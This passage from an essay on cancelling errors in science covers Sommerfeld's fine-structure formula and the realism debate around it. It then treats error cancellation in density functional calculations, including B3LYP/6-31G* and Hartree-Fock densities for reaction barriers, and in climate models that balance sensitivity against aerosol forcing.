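Erwin Schrödinger made the first of these corrections. Late in 1925, he worked out a relativistic wave equation without spin and applied it to hydrogen. *The Dirac equation* (2025) recounts that his result had Sommerfeld's quantum numbers shifted by 1/2 and did not reproduce the fine structure. In a 1956 letter that Suslov quotes, Schrödinger explained that he withdrew the paper and replaced it with a non-relativistic treatment. Dirac thought Schrödinger should have trusted his "beautiful relativistic theory" in spite of the data.

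Lorentz had also made Drude's theory less accurate with a sound correction, but Schrödinger's case had larger consequences, because he set aside a correct step over a disagreement caused by leaving out electron spin. He couldn't easily have known the cause, because George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit proposed spin only in the autumn of 1925, and Sommerfeld's formula, which the spinless wave equation failed to match, had fitted the measurements for nine years.

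### Whether the omissions count as two errors

In 1983 the physicist Lawrence Biedenharn claimed to have refuted Yourgrau and Mandelstam. He argued that wave mechanics by itself "makes no change in the answer". If so, leaving it out causes no error for the missing spin to offset. His evidence came from the theory without relativity, where orbits and waves give the same energies. They agree there because the energy depends only on the sum of the two quantum numbers in Keppeler's conditions. Adding 1/2 to each raises the sum by one, so the possible sums are still whole numbers and the energies are still Bohr's. With relativity, the energy also depends on L separately, so the extra 1/2 changes it.

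Vickers (2018), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, raises two objections to Biedenharn. First, the non-relativistic result may not carry over to the relativistic problem, which lacks a symmetry that the simpler problem has. Second, a selective realist, who credits only the working parts of a theory, would need Sommerfeld's derivation to succeed without orbits and Dirac's to succeed without spin, but Biedenharn's versions still use orbits and spin. The factor of 8/3 strengthens the first objection because it shows that wave mechanics alone changes the answer once relativity is included.

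Biedenharn also found a close parallel between the two derivations, which is harder to dismiss. Sommerfeld had simplified his problem by viewing the atom from a rotating frame, in which the rosette becomes an ordinary closed ellipse. Biedenharn found a transformation of Dirac's equation that removes the spin in a similar way. In the classical limit, this transformation becomes Sommerfeld's change to the rotating frame.

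Vickers has reached opposite verdicts on whether a realist can explain Sommerfeld's success. In *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?*, Vickers (2012) judged such an explanation "almost certainly impossible". He argued that if the assumptions in Sommerfeld's theory that are true by modern standards were enough to yield the formula, modern theory would contain them too, and physicists should be able to derive the formula from it without mentioning spin. But physicists everywhere name spin as the cause of fine structure, so Vickers concluded that Sommerfeld's derivation must depend on something false. He found it highly implausible to reply that spin effects were already implicit in Sommerfeld's theory, but called it an open question whether a realist could use Biedenharn's parallel.

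At that time he also doubted that "two errors cancelling" was the right description, because if you take the supposed errors out of Sommerfeld's theory, "you get nothing at all". That is a fair complaint about the elliptical orbits, which are essential to the derivation, but not about the omissions, which one corrects by adding something, as Schrödinger did with wave mechanics. In *Sommerfeld's Miracle*, a later essay for general readers, Vickers left the matter open and thought that Biedenharn's correspondence might suit a realist who believes only in a theory's mathematical structure.

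By 2018 Vickers was defending a version of the reply he had rejected. He first proposes a test of whether errors cancel. If two errors cancel, he argues, it must be possible to consider each separately and derive the term that one introduces and the other removes. He applies the test to the 1915 derivation of Bohr's energies, which uses Sommerfeld's whole-number conditions without relativity. Adding the missing 1/2 to each condition leaves those energies unchanged. There is no error term, so the success cannot depend on cancellation. Vickers concludes that the 1/2 is idle in this derivation.

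Vickers argues that the test cannot be applied to the relativistic formula. Dirac did not add spin as a separate assumption. It follows from the way he made quantum mechanics relativistic, so his theory has no version without it. Vickers thinks that talk of two cancelling errors is misleading because it suggests that the errors are independent. He acknowledges that Keppeler obtained the wrong formula when he included the 1/2 for waves and left out spin, but replies that Keppeler could do this only in a semiclassical framework. Vickers regards that framework as a separate theory, which contradicts Dirac's on some physical points and uses "spin" to mean the rotation of a classical axis.

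Vickers proposes that the two theories agree because they share enough structure, not because errors cancel. In Sommerfeld's theory, the turning of the ellipse keeps the total angular momentum conserved once relativity is included, and in Dirac's theory the spin does this. Neither Sommerfeld nor Dirac added his feature as a separate assumption, so Vickers finds it unsurprising that the two features have the same effect. He adds that a cautious realist need not believe that spin is a property of electrons, because Bohm's interpretation of quantum mechanics does not treat it as one.

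Sommerfeld's omissions seem to meet the separability requirement, which is a good one and rules out much loose talk about canceling errors. The claim is that he left out two effects, so the test should start from his theory and add them one at a time. This doesn't require removing spin from Dirac's equation. The Klein-Gordon equation adds wave mechanics alone, and it isn't a semiclassical approximation. Physicists can also add spin separately at the accuracy that fine structure requires. Vickers described such a calculation in 2012, with separate energy terms for the relativistic and spin corrections.

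Vickers's claim that the 1/2 is idle also fails in the relativistic case. He writes that Sommerfeld's derivation works equally well with or without the 1/2 in its conditions, which is true for Bohr's energies. But adding the 1/2 to Sommerfeld's relativistic derivation, which contains no spin, gives the Klein-Gordon levels and the wrong splitting. The appeal to Bohm's interpretation does not help, because a physicist who denies that spin is a property of the electron still has to include the spin term when calculating the energies.

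Vickers has better reason to doubt that the two errors are independent. Errors can be separable, meaning that either can be corrected alone, and still have a common source that fixes their sizes. Drude's errors were like this because both came from his mistaken picture of how energy is distributed among the electrons. In Sommerfeld's case, Keppeler's own integrals imply that the turning of the spin axis equals the turning of the ellipse. This is close to what Vickers needs, because it ties the missing spin to a feature of the orbits that Sommerfeld did include.

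An older result by Wolfgang Pauli also supports a link. As *Dirac's fine-structure formula for an "abnormally high" nuclear charge* recounts, Pauli showed in 1932 that the wave effects and the spin effects in Dirac's equation are of the same order of magnitude. Neglecting both leaves the classical relativistic motion of a spinless particle, which Sommerfeld used.

Sommerfeld's theory therefore deserves credit for part of the formula. He was right that quantized energies and relativity together produce the splitting, which is enough to explain why its size is of order α² compared with the main energies. The theory deserves no credit for its account of the electron as a point on a definite path, with no wave behaviour and no spin. The exact whole numbers in the formula came out right because the two corrections he omitted always add up to a whole number. Biedenharn's parallel partly explains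 why they do, so calling the cancellation pure luck seems too strong.

### What the theory got wrong before 1925

No measurement of the energy levels could have exposed the omissions at the time, because the two halves combine in the same way for every level. The same is true for one-electron ions with a larger nuclear charge, such as helium with one electron removed. In Berkeley's parabola, the errors also matched at every point on the curve. Unlike the parabola, Sommerfeld's theory made predictions about other quantities, and several of them failed.

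The formula gives the energies that an atom can have but not which jumps between them occur. If every jump occurs, the theory predicts lines that experimenters did not find. Sommerfeld and others therefore added selection rules, which forbid certain jumps, and rules for the brightness of each line. Vickers reports that the historian Helge Kragh counted six versions of the theory between 1916 and 1926 that differed only in these rules. All of them disagreed with experiment somewhere. The rules were largely ad hoc, so the theory's agreement with the observed lines was never as good as the formula alone suggests.

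The theory also could not fully account for how a magnetic field splits spectral lines, even in hydrogen. Sommerfeld's attempt to explain the more complicated patterns failed because they depend on spin. Here the error from omitting spin was not cancelled by the error from omitting wave mechanics. The theory also failed for ordinary helium, which has two electrons, and for heavier atoms.

Physicists nevertheless trusted Sommerfeld's account of hydrogen, and they had reasons to. Friedrich Paschen wrote to him in 1916 that his own measurements agreed "everywhere most beautifully" with the predicted fine structure. Sommerfeld had known that the lines were split and had expected a second quantum number to produce extra levels, but he hadn't adjusted anything to match the measured spacings. The formula also predicted lines that nobody had yet observed. Albert Einstein called the work a revelation,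 and Max Planck compared it to the prediction of Neptune, which suggests that Planck took the elliptical orbits to be as real as the planet.

Physicists also had plausible ways to explain the failures without giving up the formula. The lines are so close together that they were hard to measure, and experimenters got different results. In 1919 Hendrik Kramers showed that stray electric fields in the apparatus would disturb the fine structure, so physicists could expect some disagreement even if the theory was right. They could blame the failures in heavier atoms on the unknown ways in which electrons affect one another. A few people objected, including a physicist named Lau, who wrote in 1924 that there was still no good theoretical explanation of hydrogen's double lines. But Kragh finds that mainstream physicists thought Paschen's confirmation decisive and did not consider the contrary evidence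 a serious problem. As late as February 1925, Heisenberg wrote that "the hydrogen atom is in good shape".

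## Density functional calculations in chemistry

Drude and Sommerfeld did not know that their theories had benefited from offsetting errors, but chemists who compute the energies of molecules often know that their method contains such errors, and many use it anyway. Their usual method, density functional theory, finds the lowest energy of a molecule's electrons from the electron density, the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point in space.

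The full quantum equation for a molecule needs a function with three coordinates for every electron, or thirty coordinates for a single molecule of water. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density, which has only three coordinates, determines the lowest energy. A year later Kohn and Lu Sham wrote this energy as a sum of four terms:

E[n] = T[n] + V[n] + J[n] + E_xc[n].

The brackets mean that each term depends on the whole density n. T is the kinetic energy the electrons would have if they did not repel one another, V is their attraction to the nuclei, and J is the repulsion within the density, treated as a smooth cloud of charge. The last term, the exchange-correlation energy, makes up the difference from the true energy. Exchange comes from the quantum rule that keeps electrons of the same spin apart, and it removes each electron's repulsion with itself, which J wrongly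 includes. Correlation lowers the energy further because electrons avoid one another.

Chemists have no formula for E_xc that they can evaluate exactly for any molecule, so practical calculations use an approximation, called a functional. The computer then adjusts the density to minimize the approximate energy.

### The local density approximation

Kohn and Sham proposed the simplest functional, the local density approximation. It treats the electrons at each point as if they belonged to a uniform gas of the same density. Density varies steeply inside an atom, so this looks like a poor assumption, and it does give poor values for exchange and correlation separately. The standard figures for helium, in hartrees (one hartree is about 627.5 kilocalories per mole), are:

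| | Exact | Local density approximation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | −1.026 | −0.884 | +0.142 |
| Correlation | −0.042 | −0.112 | −0.070 |
| Sum | −1.068 | −0.996 | +0.072 |

The approximation makes exchange 14 per cent too weak and correlation more than twice as strong as it should be, but their sum is off by only 7 per cent. Replacing the approximate exchange with the exact value removes the larger error, yet the total error barely shrinks, going from +0.072 to −0.070. Correcting only the correlation doubles the original error.

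A constraint explains much of this cancellation. Suppose one of a molecule's N electrons is at a particular point r. Only N − 1 others remain, although the density adds up to N. The density of the other electrons must therefore fall short of n by exactly one electron in total, and most of the shortfall lies close to r. Physicists call this shortfall the exchange-correlation hole. If h(r, r′) is its depth at the point r′, then

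∫ h(r, r′) dr′ = −1.

The exchange-correlation energy is half the electrostatic energy between the electrons and their holes, with the holes averaged over strengths of repulsion from zero to the real one. The local density approximation takes its hole from the uniform electron gas. Since that gas is a possible physical system, its hole contains exactly one missing electron, as the real hole does, so a hole that is too shallow near the electron must be too deep further out. The energy also depends only on how much of the hole lies at each distance from the electron, so errors in how the hole is distributed over directions at a given distance do not affect it.

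The same rule links the errors in exchange and correlation. In a uniform gas the exchange part of the hole spreads widely, and correlation pulls the combined hole closer to the electron. In an atom the exchange hole is already compact, because it cannot extend far beyond the atom, so correlation changes it less. Using the gas's hole for an atom therefore causes both errors, making exchange too weak and correlation too strong. The rule fixes the hole's total charge but not its shape, so the errors in the energies cancel only partly.

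An attempt to improve the local density approximation provided a good test of this explanation. The obvious correction is to add terms for how steeply the density changes. The simplest version often made results worse, and its hole violated the sum rule. In 1985 John Perdew cut off the exchange hole so that it again contained one electron, and the results improved. Functionals that account for the steepness of the density while satisfying the sum rule became standard, including PBE, which Perdew, Kieron Burke and Matthias Ernzerhof published in 1996.

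### B3LYP with a small basis set

No such rule connects the errors in B3LYP/6-31G*, one of the most popular methods in computational chemistry. B3LYP is a functional that mixes in 20 per cent exact exchange. 6-31G* is a basis set, the fixed collection of functions from which the computer builds the electrons' orbitals. It is small and dates from 1972, when computers were much slower.

B3LYP makes molecules bind too weakly because it omits London dispersion, a weak attraction that arises when fluctuations in one electron cloud induce matching fluctuations in another. Between distant atoms, this attraction falls off as 1/R⁶, where R is their separation. The small basis set makes molecules bind too strongly. When two molecules approach, each can use the other's basis functions to describe its own electrons better, which lowers the energy of the pair but not of the separate molecules. Chemists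 call this false attraction basis set superposition error. *Small Atomic Orbital Basis Set First-Principles Quantum Chemical Methods* (Sure, Brandenburg and Grimme, 2016) reports that the error can exceed 40 per cent of the binding energy and is worst for basis sets of about this size.

The false attraction decays exponentially with distance, much faster than dispersion, so even if the two effects matched exactly for a pair of benzene molecules at their preferred separation, they would not match at other separations. Sure and colleagues calculated both effects for 66 pairs of molecules at eight distances each, using a similar small basis set and a different functional. The effects roughly cancelled on average, but for individual pairs either could be larger.

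"Why the standard B3LYP/6-31G* model chemistry should not be used" (Kruse, Goerigk and Grimme, 2012) applies a correction for each of the two errors. One adds the missing dispersion atom pair by atom pair, and the other estimates the false attraction from the positions of the atoms. The tests included reactions of carbon-60 and GMTKN30, a large collection of reference energies for reactions, barriers and weakly bound molecules. Sure and colleagues report that the two corrections together reduced the weighted average error on GMTKN30 from 8.8 to 6.9 kilocalories per mole. On 22 weakly bound pairs, the average error fell from 2.67 to 0.88.

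Goerigk and the chemist Jeffrey Reimers also applied the corrections one at a time when computing the shapes of five small peptides. Uncorrected 6-31G* calculations misplaced atoms by about 0.5 ångströms. Removing only the false attraction increased the error, as expected if it had been compensating for missing dispersion. Adding only dispersion reduced the error to slightly below the roughly 0.15 ångströms that both corrections gave together. Judged on these peptides alone, removing the false attraction would seem unnecessary.

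The errors do not always cancel well enough to make correction unnecessary. When Sure and colleagues tested B3LYP with another small basis set on molecular crystals, it did fairly well on crystals held together by both hydrogen bonds and dispersion. It bound ice too strongly, because the false attraction dominated, and bound crystals that rely on dispersion too weakly. They conclude that chemists are "not justified" in relying on the compensation when they can correct both errors. Many chemists were slow to change. Among articles that used B3LYP, those with small basis sets outnumbered those with the next size up by about 3.5 to 1 between 1995 and 2005, and by 3 to 1 in the following decade.

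### Reaction barriers and the density

In most reactions, the atoms have to pass through a high-energy arrangement called the transition state. The barrier height is the energy of the transition state minus that of the starting materials, and it largely controls the speed of the reaction. At room temperature, an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole in the barrier height changes the predicted speed about tenfold. Barrier heights calculated with PBE and similar functionals are much too low.

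Chemists have known for more than thirty years that functionals like PBE give better reaction barriers when they are applied to the density from a Hartree-Fock calculation instead of their own. Hartree-Fock is an older method that treats exchange exactly and ignores correlation. PBE and similar functionals do not fully remove each electron's repulsion with itself, so they spread the electrons out too much. Hartree-Fock removes this self-repulsion completely, so the usual explanation for the better barriers was that its densities are more accurate.

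Kim, Sim and Burke (2012), in *Understanding and reducing errors in density functional calculations*, provided a way to test this. They divided the total error into two parts:

functional error = E_approx[n_exact] − E_exact[n_exact]

density-driven error = E_approx[n_approx] − E_approx[n_exact].

The functional error is the error that would remain if the approximate functional were evaluated on the exact density. The density-driven error is the further change from using an approximate density, and the two add up to the total error. A functional's own density gives the lowest energy for that functional, but it need not be the best density to use. *Improving results by improving densities* (2022) points out that the lowest energy of an approximate functional may be well below the true energy.

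Either the functional error or the density-driven error can be the larger one. *The Importance of being consistent* (2016) derives a case in which the density-driven error is three times the functional error. The case uses Thomas-Fermi theory, an early method that approximates even the kinetic energy from the density. Modern functionals usually have small density-driven errors. *Quantifying Density Errors in DFT* (2018) found one small test case in which PBE's total error was almost zero only because the two errors cancelled, and called the result accidental.

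Kanungo, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *Unconventional Error Cancellation Explains the Success of Hartree-Fock Density Functional Theory*, measured both parts for the reaction of a hydrogen molecule with a fluorine atom, H₂ + F → H + HF. They took the exact energies and densities from coupled-cluster theory, a far more expensive method that works with the electrons' wavefunction. PBE's kinetic energy term also requires orbitals, so they worked backwards from each accurate density to the orbitals that produce it. They repeated the analysis for several functionals, including SCAN, a more recent one that obeys more of the known constraints. The barrier heights and errors, in kilocalories per mole, were:

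| Functional and density | Barrier | Functional error | Density-driven error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBE, own density | −12.6 | −11.8 | −2.2 | −14.0 |
| PBE, Hartree-Fock density | 0.9 | −11.8 | +11.3 | −0.5 |
| SCAN, own density | −7.4 | −7.8 | −1.0 | −8.8 |
| SCAN, Hartree-Fock density | 2.1 | −7.8 | +8.5 | +0.7 |
| Coupled cluster | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With its own density, PBE predicts no barrier. With the Hartree-Fock density, it predicts a barrier of 0.9, within half a kilocalorie of the right answer, although the density-driven error is five times larger and has the opposite sign. Giving PBE the accurate density removes the density-driven error but leaves the functional error of −11.8, so the predicted barrier falls to −10.4. Since a more accurate density makes the result much worse, the Hartree-Fock density must work because its error nearly cancels the functional error,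 not because it is accurate.

An earlier study of 76 barriers, *Understanding density driven errors for reaction barrier heights* (2022), had pointed to the same conclusion. The researchers expected Hartree-Fock densities to reduce the density-driven error but found error cancellation instead. They had no exact densities for so many reactions, so they used densities from three other functionals as stand-ins. For PBE's own density in the hydrogen and fluorine reaction, the stand-ins gave density-driven errors from −1.3 to −6.4, which left some doubt about the size of these errors. The coupled-cluster calculation gave −2.2.

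This kind of test is practical only for small molecules because the reference calculation takes so much computation. *Measuring density-driven errors using Kohn-Sham inversion* (2020) notes that an accurate density takes at least as much computation as the accurate energy. Kanungo and colleagues put the practical limit for the whole procedure at about 30 electrons. A chemist who can split the error for a molecule therefore already has an accurate energy for it, and has to hope that what holds for small molecules also holds for large ones.

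The split also depends on which density is used to measure the functional error. It uses the exact density, but one could equally use the Hartree-Fock density and then measure how far that density raises the exact energy. Kanungo and colleagues give some reason to think the two parts would then be much smaller. They compared SCAN with a version containing 50 per cent exact exchange, as a stand-in for the exact functional, and the two agreed much better on densities close to Hartree-Fock's. On this reading, SCAN does well partly because it has a density that suits it. However, the replacement of 0.9 by −10.4 doesn't depend on how the error is divided, and it still rules out the claim that a more accurate density fixed PBE's barrier.

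### Whether a known cancellation is still luck

Chemists can explain something about each of these cancellations, but that may not be enough to rule out luck. Pizzochero illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which two friends meet by coincidence in a market and each can explain why he was there. Similarly, chemists understand why the B3LYP functional omits dispersion and why the 6-31G* basis set adds a false attraction, but the causes are unrelated. A chemist who knows both causes still can't tell from them whether the errors will cancel in a new molecule, so a good result there is still lucky.

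The local density approximation is different because the sum rule for the hole limits both errors, so its users can predict that a correction that breaks the rule will probably make the results worse. Chemists also make some errors cancel deliberately. They mostly want energy differences, and the error in the energy of an atom's innermost electrons is nearly the same before and after a reaction, so subtraction removes most of it. Sure and colleagues say that almost all quantum-chemical simulations rely on this kind of cancellation. Basis set superposition error appears when the cancellation fails because the combined molecules have more basis functions available than the separate ones.

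Hartree-Fock densities for barriers fall somewhere in between. Kanungo and colleagues think the cancellation is too reliable to be accidental, and they can explain the sign and rough size of the density-driven error. Imagine moving gradually from the functional's own density (a = 0), which is too spread out, to the Hartree-Fock density (a = 1), which is too concentrated. The exact density lies roughly between them, at some a = q. The functional's energy is lowest at its own density and rises approximately as Ca², where C is a positive constant, so

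density-driven error with own density ≈ −Cq²

density-driven error with Hartree-Fock density ≈ C(1 − q²).

They estimate that q is between 0.3 and 0.5. If q = 0.4, the second error should be about 5.3 times the first. PBE's figures of 11.3 and 2.2 give a ratio of 5.1.

This does not explain why the density-driven error should match the functional error. Kanungo and colleagues suggest, only as a possibility, that functionals like SCAN become more accurate as the density becomes more concentrated. They explain the functional error's sign better. Most transition states in the set of 76 barriers probably resemble a stretched molecule with an unpaired electron, for which these functionals give energies that are too low. In a stretched hydrogen molecule, whose electrons are paired, the functional error is large and positive, so a positive density-driven error could not cancel it, but none of the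 76 transition states seems to be of that kind.

The method's failures fit this account. Two water molecules bind with an energy of −5.1 kilocalories per mole, and PBE with its own density gives −5.2. PBE has almost no functional error here for a density-driven error to offset, and using the Hartree-Fock density worsens the result to −4.4. For the reverse reaction of hydrogen fluoride with a hydrogen atom, the local density approximation gives a barrier that is 8.5 kilocalories per mole too low with its own density and 9.3 too high with the Hartree-Fock density. A chemist who knows these limits can reasonably use the method for barriers like those in the tests, even if the Hartree-Fock density is inaccurate.

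### Functionals learned from data

Researchers can train a neural network to act as the functional instead of deriving one. If they train it only on energies, the training penalizes only the total error, so a functional error of −11.8 with a density-driven error of +11.3 scores the same as a functional error of −0.5 with no density-driven error.

The clearest evidence that this matters comes from functionals with handwritten formulas fitted to data. In 2017 Michael Medvedev, Perdew and three colleagues compared the densities that 128 functionals gave for small atoms and ions. The densities improved along with the energies until the early 2000s, then tended to get worse. The researchers blamed functionals fitted to energies with few physical constraints. Such functionals could give better energies from worse densities, as one would expect if fitting rewarded compensating errors. But worse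 densities do not prove that errors cancelled. *Quantifying Density Errors in DFT* argues that the density contributes only a small fraction of the energy error in most calculations, so a density can get worse by some mathematical measure without affecting the energy much.

DeepMind turned theoretical constraints into training examples for DM21, a neural-network functional it published in 2021. According to theory, the energy of an isolated atom should change along a straight line as its number of electrons goes from one whole number to the next. Functionals like PBE give energies that curve below the line and spread electrons out too much, while Hartree-Fock gives energies that curve above it and concentrates electrons too much. DeepMind therefore added imaginary atoms with fractional numbers of electrons to the training data. This targets a shared cause of functional and density errors,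 so there is less need to offset one with the other. DM21 did well on a test of molecules being pulled apart, but Igor Gerasimov and colleagues objected in 2022 that the training examples were too similar to the test for this result to show that the network had learned a general rule. DeepMind's researchers disputed this.

Microsoft Research took a more data-driven approach with Skala in 2025, building in only a few constraints and training on a very large set of energies from accurate wavefunction methods. Skala's errors are about one kilocalorie per mole for the energy needed to separate small molecules into atoms. The researchers first trained it on densities from B3LYP, so the network could learn to compensate for B3LYP's density errors. They then trained it further on Skala's own densities, which matches how chemists will use the functional. The targets are still energies, however, so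 good results do not show that the functional and density-driven errors are each small.

Training a functional on densities as well as energies addresses compensating errors more directly than training on energies alone. A density has a value at every point in a molecule, so it constrains a functional far more than a single energy does. In 2020, Ryo Nagai and colleagues trained a network on accurate energies and densities for a few small molecules. The network then performed about as well as standard functionals on hundreds of other molecules.

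Checking a functional's density can also mislead. *Functional and Density-Driven Errors in Density Functional Theory* (2026) split the errors of many functionals for silicon, salt and copper into functional and density-driven parts, using quantum Monte Carlo, an accurate simulation method, as the reference. Functionals with better densities generally had smaller density-driven errors in all three solids, and the two matched closely for salt. For silicon, some functionals of PBE's type had fairly poor densities but small density-driven errors, possibly because errors at different points in the crystal cancelled when added up. For copper, some functionals with accurate densities still had density-driven errors that were not especially small.

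## Climate models that match twentieth-century warming

Climate models simulate how the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice respond to influences such as greenhouse gases. In 2007 the climate modeller Jeffrey Kiehl pointed out that the models he considered all reproduced the global warming of the twentieth century to within 25 per cent, even though such models differed by a factor of two or three in the warming they predicted for a doubling of carbon dioxide. This was possible partly because modellers had combined stronger responses to greenhouse gases with stronger cooling from air pollution.

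### Two ways to warm by 0.7 degrees

A forcing is a change in the balance between the energy Earth absorbs from the Sun and the energy it sends back to space, measured in watts per square metre (W/m²). Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 3.7 W/m². Climate sensitivity is the warming that each unit of forcing eventually causes, though scientists usually quote it as the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. *Uncertainty in climate sensitivity* (Schwartz, 2008) gives a central estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C.

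Aerosols are fine particles suspended in the air, such as sulphates from burning coal and oil. They exert a negative forcing because they reflect sunlight and make clouds more reflective. Scientists know the greenhouse forcing fairly well but the aerosol forcing poorly. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) could only narrow the total human forcing to between 0.6 and 2.4 W/m².

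Some of the energy from a forcing goes into heating the ocean. Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, uses the energy balance

Q = F − T/S,

where F is the total forcing, T the surface warming so far, S the sensitivity per unit of forcing and Q the rate at which the ocean takes up heat. The observed values are about 0.7°C for T and 0.7 W/m² for Q. Suppose that Q grows in proportion to the warming, by 1 W/m² for each degree, which fits these values. Then

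T = F / (1/S + 1).

The table applies this formula to two invented models, both with a past greenhouse forcing of 2.6 W/m². In the future case, greenhouse forcing is 5 W/m² and aerosol forcing is zero.

| | Less sensitive model | More sensitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Warming for doubled carbon dioxide | 1.85°C | 3.7°C |
| Past warming from greenhouse gases | 0.87°C | 1.30°C |
| Aerosol forcing | −0.5 W/m² | −1.2 W/m² |
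| Past cooling from aerosols | −0.17°C | −0.60°C |
| Net past warming | 0.70°C | 0.70°C |
| Future warming | 1.67°C | 2.50°C |
| Future warming once the ocean has caught up | 2.50°C | 5.00°C |

The two models simulate the same past warming but project different future warming. If the less sensitive model is right, the other contains two compensating errors. Correcting only its aerosol forcing would raise its simulated past warming to 1.05°C, and correcting only its sensitivity would lower it to 0.47°C.

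If greenhouse and aerosol forcing grew in proportion, the two models would agree at any level of warming. But carbon dioxide accumulates in the air for centuries, while rain washes most aerosols out within days or weeks, so when countries clean up their air, they reduce the aerosol forcing but not the greenhouse forcing.

### The compensation across generations of models

Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, found this pattern in published simulations from nine models that couple an atmosphere to an ocean and two simpler energy balance models. The total human forcing differed by slightly more than a factor of two, and the more sensitive models had the smaller forcings. Much of the difference came from the aerosol forcing, which varied threefold. *Kiehl (2007) on Tuning GCMs* (2007), a post on Climate Audit, a blog critical of climate modelling,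 reproduces long passages from the paper.

The energy balance requires a spread of about this size. A model with a sensitivity of 1.5°C needs a forcing of 2.4 W/m² to produce the observed warming, and one with a sensitivity of 4.5°C needs only 1.3 W/m².

The climate scientist Eduardo Zorita, who sent the paper to Climate Audit, took it as an admission that modellers had chosen forcings to fit the temperature record. Kiehl's comparison shows the correlation but not its cause. Modelling groups had no standard dataset for aerosols, so they used different values, and in many models the aerosol forcing was a result of the simulation.

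Knutti repeated the comparison with CMIP3, the collection of models behind the IPCC's 2007 report. (CMIP is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which modelling groups run the same experiments.) The correlation between sensitivity and forcing was about −0.5, similar to that in the older models Kiehl compared. That accounts for only a quarter of the variation in forcing, so other differences between the models matter too. RealClimate (2005), a blog by climate scientists, had already argued that others were overstating the link between aerosol forcing and sensitivity.

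Knutti tested how the correlation affected projections by running a simpler climate model many times with different sensitivities and aerosol forcings, then selecting sets of runs in which the two were correlated to different degrees. Compared with no correlation, a correlation of −0.5 narrowed the spread of simulated temperatures by about 20 per cent. A correlation of −0.8 narrowed it by more than half in the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries, but the effect was small by 2100 because greenhouse gases then dominated. Knutti concluded that the compensation in CMIP3 had not seriously distorted the range of long-term projections.

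Knutti worried more about the omitted effects of aerosols on clouds. Only 7 of 23 CMIP3 models included the brightening of clouds by aerosols, and only 5 included a further effect. If these effects added just −0.5 W/m², the models' average sensitivity would have to rise by at least 2°C, to 5.2°C, to keep the match with past warming. He thought the total aerosol effect was most likely smaller than most aerosol models suggested. If it turned out to be large, the match would be "partly spurious".

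Many later models did include the effect of aerosols on clouds, and this effect became part of the compensation. Wang, Soden and colleagues (2021), in *Compensation Between Cloud Feedback and Aerosol-Cloud Interaction in CMIP6 Models*, studied 30 models whose sensitivities ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C. Much of this range came from cloud feedback, the extra warming or cooling caused by changes in clouds as the climate warms. Models with a more positive cloud feedback, which amplifies warming, also had stronger cooling from the effect of aerosols on clouds. Each quantity accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in the other.

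The figure was 83 per cent among the 15 models that best matched past warming and 17 per cent among the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest that tuning to the temperature record may be responsible. However, dividing the models this way would create some of the contrast even without tuning, because if the two quantities varied independently, the models that matched would be the ones in which they happened to offset each other. The correlation across all 30 models is better evidence that tuning or physics links the two quantities.

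Wang and colleagues looked for a physical link between the aerosol effect and the cloud feedback and found no evidence of one, but the way models form rain may link them. Modellers have to choose how quickly cloud droplets merge into raindrops. In experiments with two climate models, a faster rate went with a stronger aerosol effect and also made clouds thicken less as the climate warmed, which makes the cloud feedback more positive. The two errors could therefore have a common source, as Drude's did. That would explain why they vary together, but not why they should be the right size to cancel.

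The difference in warming between the hemispheres can help distinguish these models, even though global average temperature can't. Most industrial aerosols are in the Northern Hemisphere, while carbon dioxide spreads around the globe. In the models with the strongest cloud feedback and aerosol cooling, the Southern Hemisphere therefore warmed more than the Northern in the later twentieth century. Models with weaker feedback and cooling fit the observations better.

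The timing of temperature changes provides another test, because aerosol cooling grew quickly in the middle of the century and then levelled off. *The role of anthropogenic aerosols in the anomalous cooling* (2021) examines CMIP6 models that ran too cold between 1960 and 1990 and finds that aerosols' effects on clouds account for 64 to 87 per cent of the models' aerosol forcing per unit of aerosol. Reducing the aerosol emissions in one British model brought its temperatures closer to the record.

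In 2025 climate scientists still disagreed about the size of both climate sensitivity and aerosol forcing. The IPCC's 2021 report had put sensitivity at about 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, and aerosol forcing between −0.4 and −1.7 W/m². James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2025 that the IPCC had underestimated both, and that sensitivity was about 4.5°C. They based part of their argument on a 2020 limit on sulphur in ship fuel, which reduced aerosols over the oceans while greenhouse gases kept rising. Other estimates of the resulting forcing were much smaller. Also in 2025, Gunnar Myhre and colleagues compared models with satellite measurements of the growing imbalance in Earth's energy budget since 2001. Models with sensitivities below 2.5°C did not reproduce the trend. This is evidence against combining low sensitivity with weak aerosol cooling, while the difference between the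 hemispheres is evidence against combining very high sensitivity with very strong aerosol cooling.

### Clouds that are too few and too bright

Errors can also cancel inside a single climate model. In 2012, Christine Nam and colleagues compared several models with satellite observations of low clouds over tropical oceans. The models had too little cloud, but the clouds were too reflective. These errors partly cancelled, so the models simulated reflected sunlight more accurately than they simulated the clouds themselves. Ten years later, Dimitra Konsta and colleagues found the same problem in six CMIP6 models.

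Suppose that clouds really cover half of a region and reflect 40 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, while the sea between them reflects 10 per cent. The region as a whole reflects

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25,

or 25 per cent. A model in which clouds cover only 30 per cent of the region but reflect 60 per cent of the light gives

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25.

If a modeller corrects only the cloud cover, the region reflects 35 per cent of sunlight; correcting only the brightness gives 19 per cent. With 340 W/m² of incoming sunlight, about the global average, these are errors of 34 and −20 W/m². Both are much larger in magnitude than the 3.7 W/m² from doubled carbon dioxide.

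Whether the errors still cancel in a warmer climate depends on how the clouds change. If warming removes a tenth of the cloud in both the real region and the model, reflection falls by the same amount in each. If it instead clears the same area in both, say 5 per cent of the region, reflection falls by 5.1 W/m² in the real region and 8.5 W/m² in the model. The model then exaggerates the warming effect of losing cloud, although it reflects the right amount of light today.

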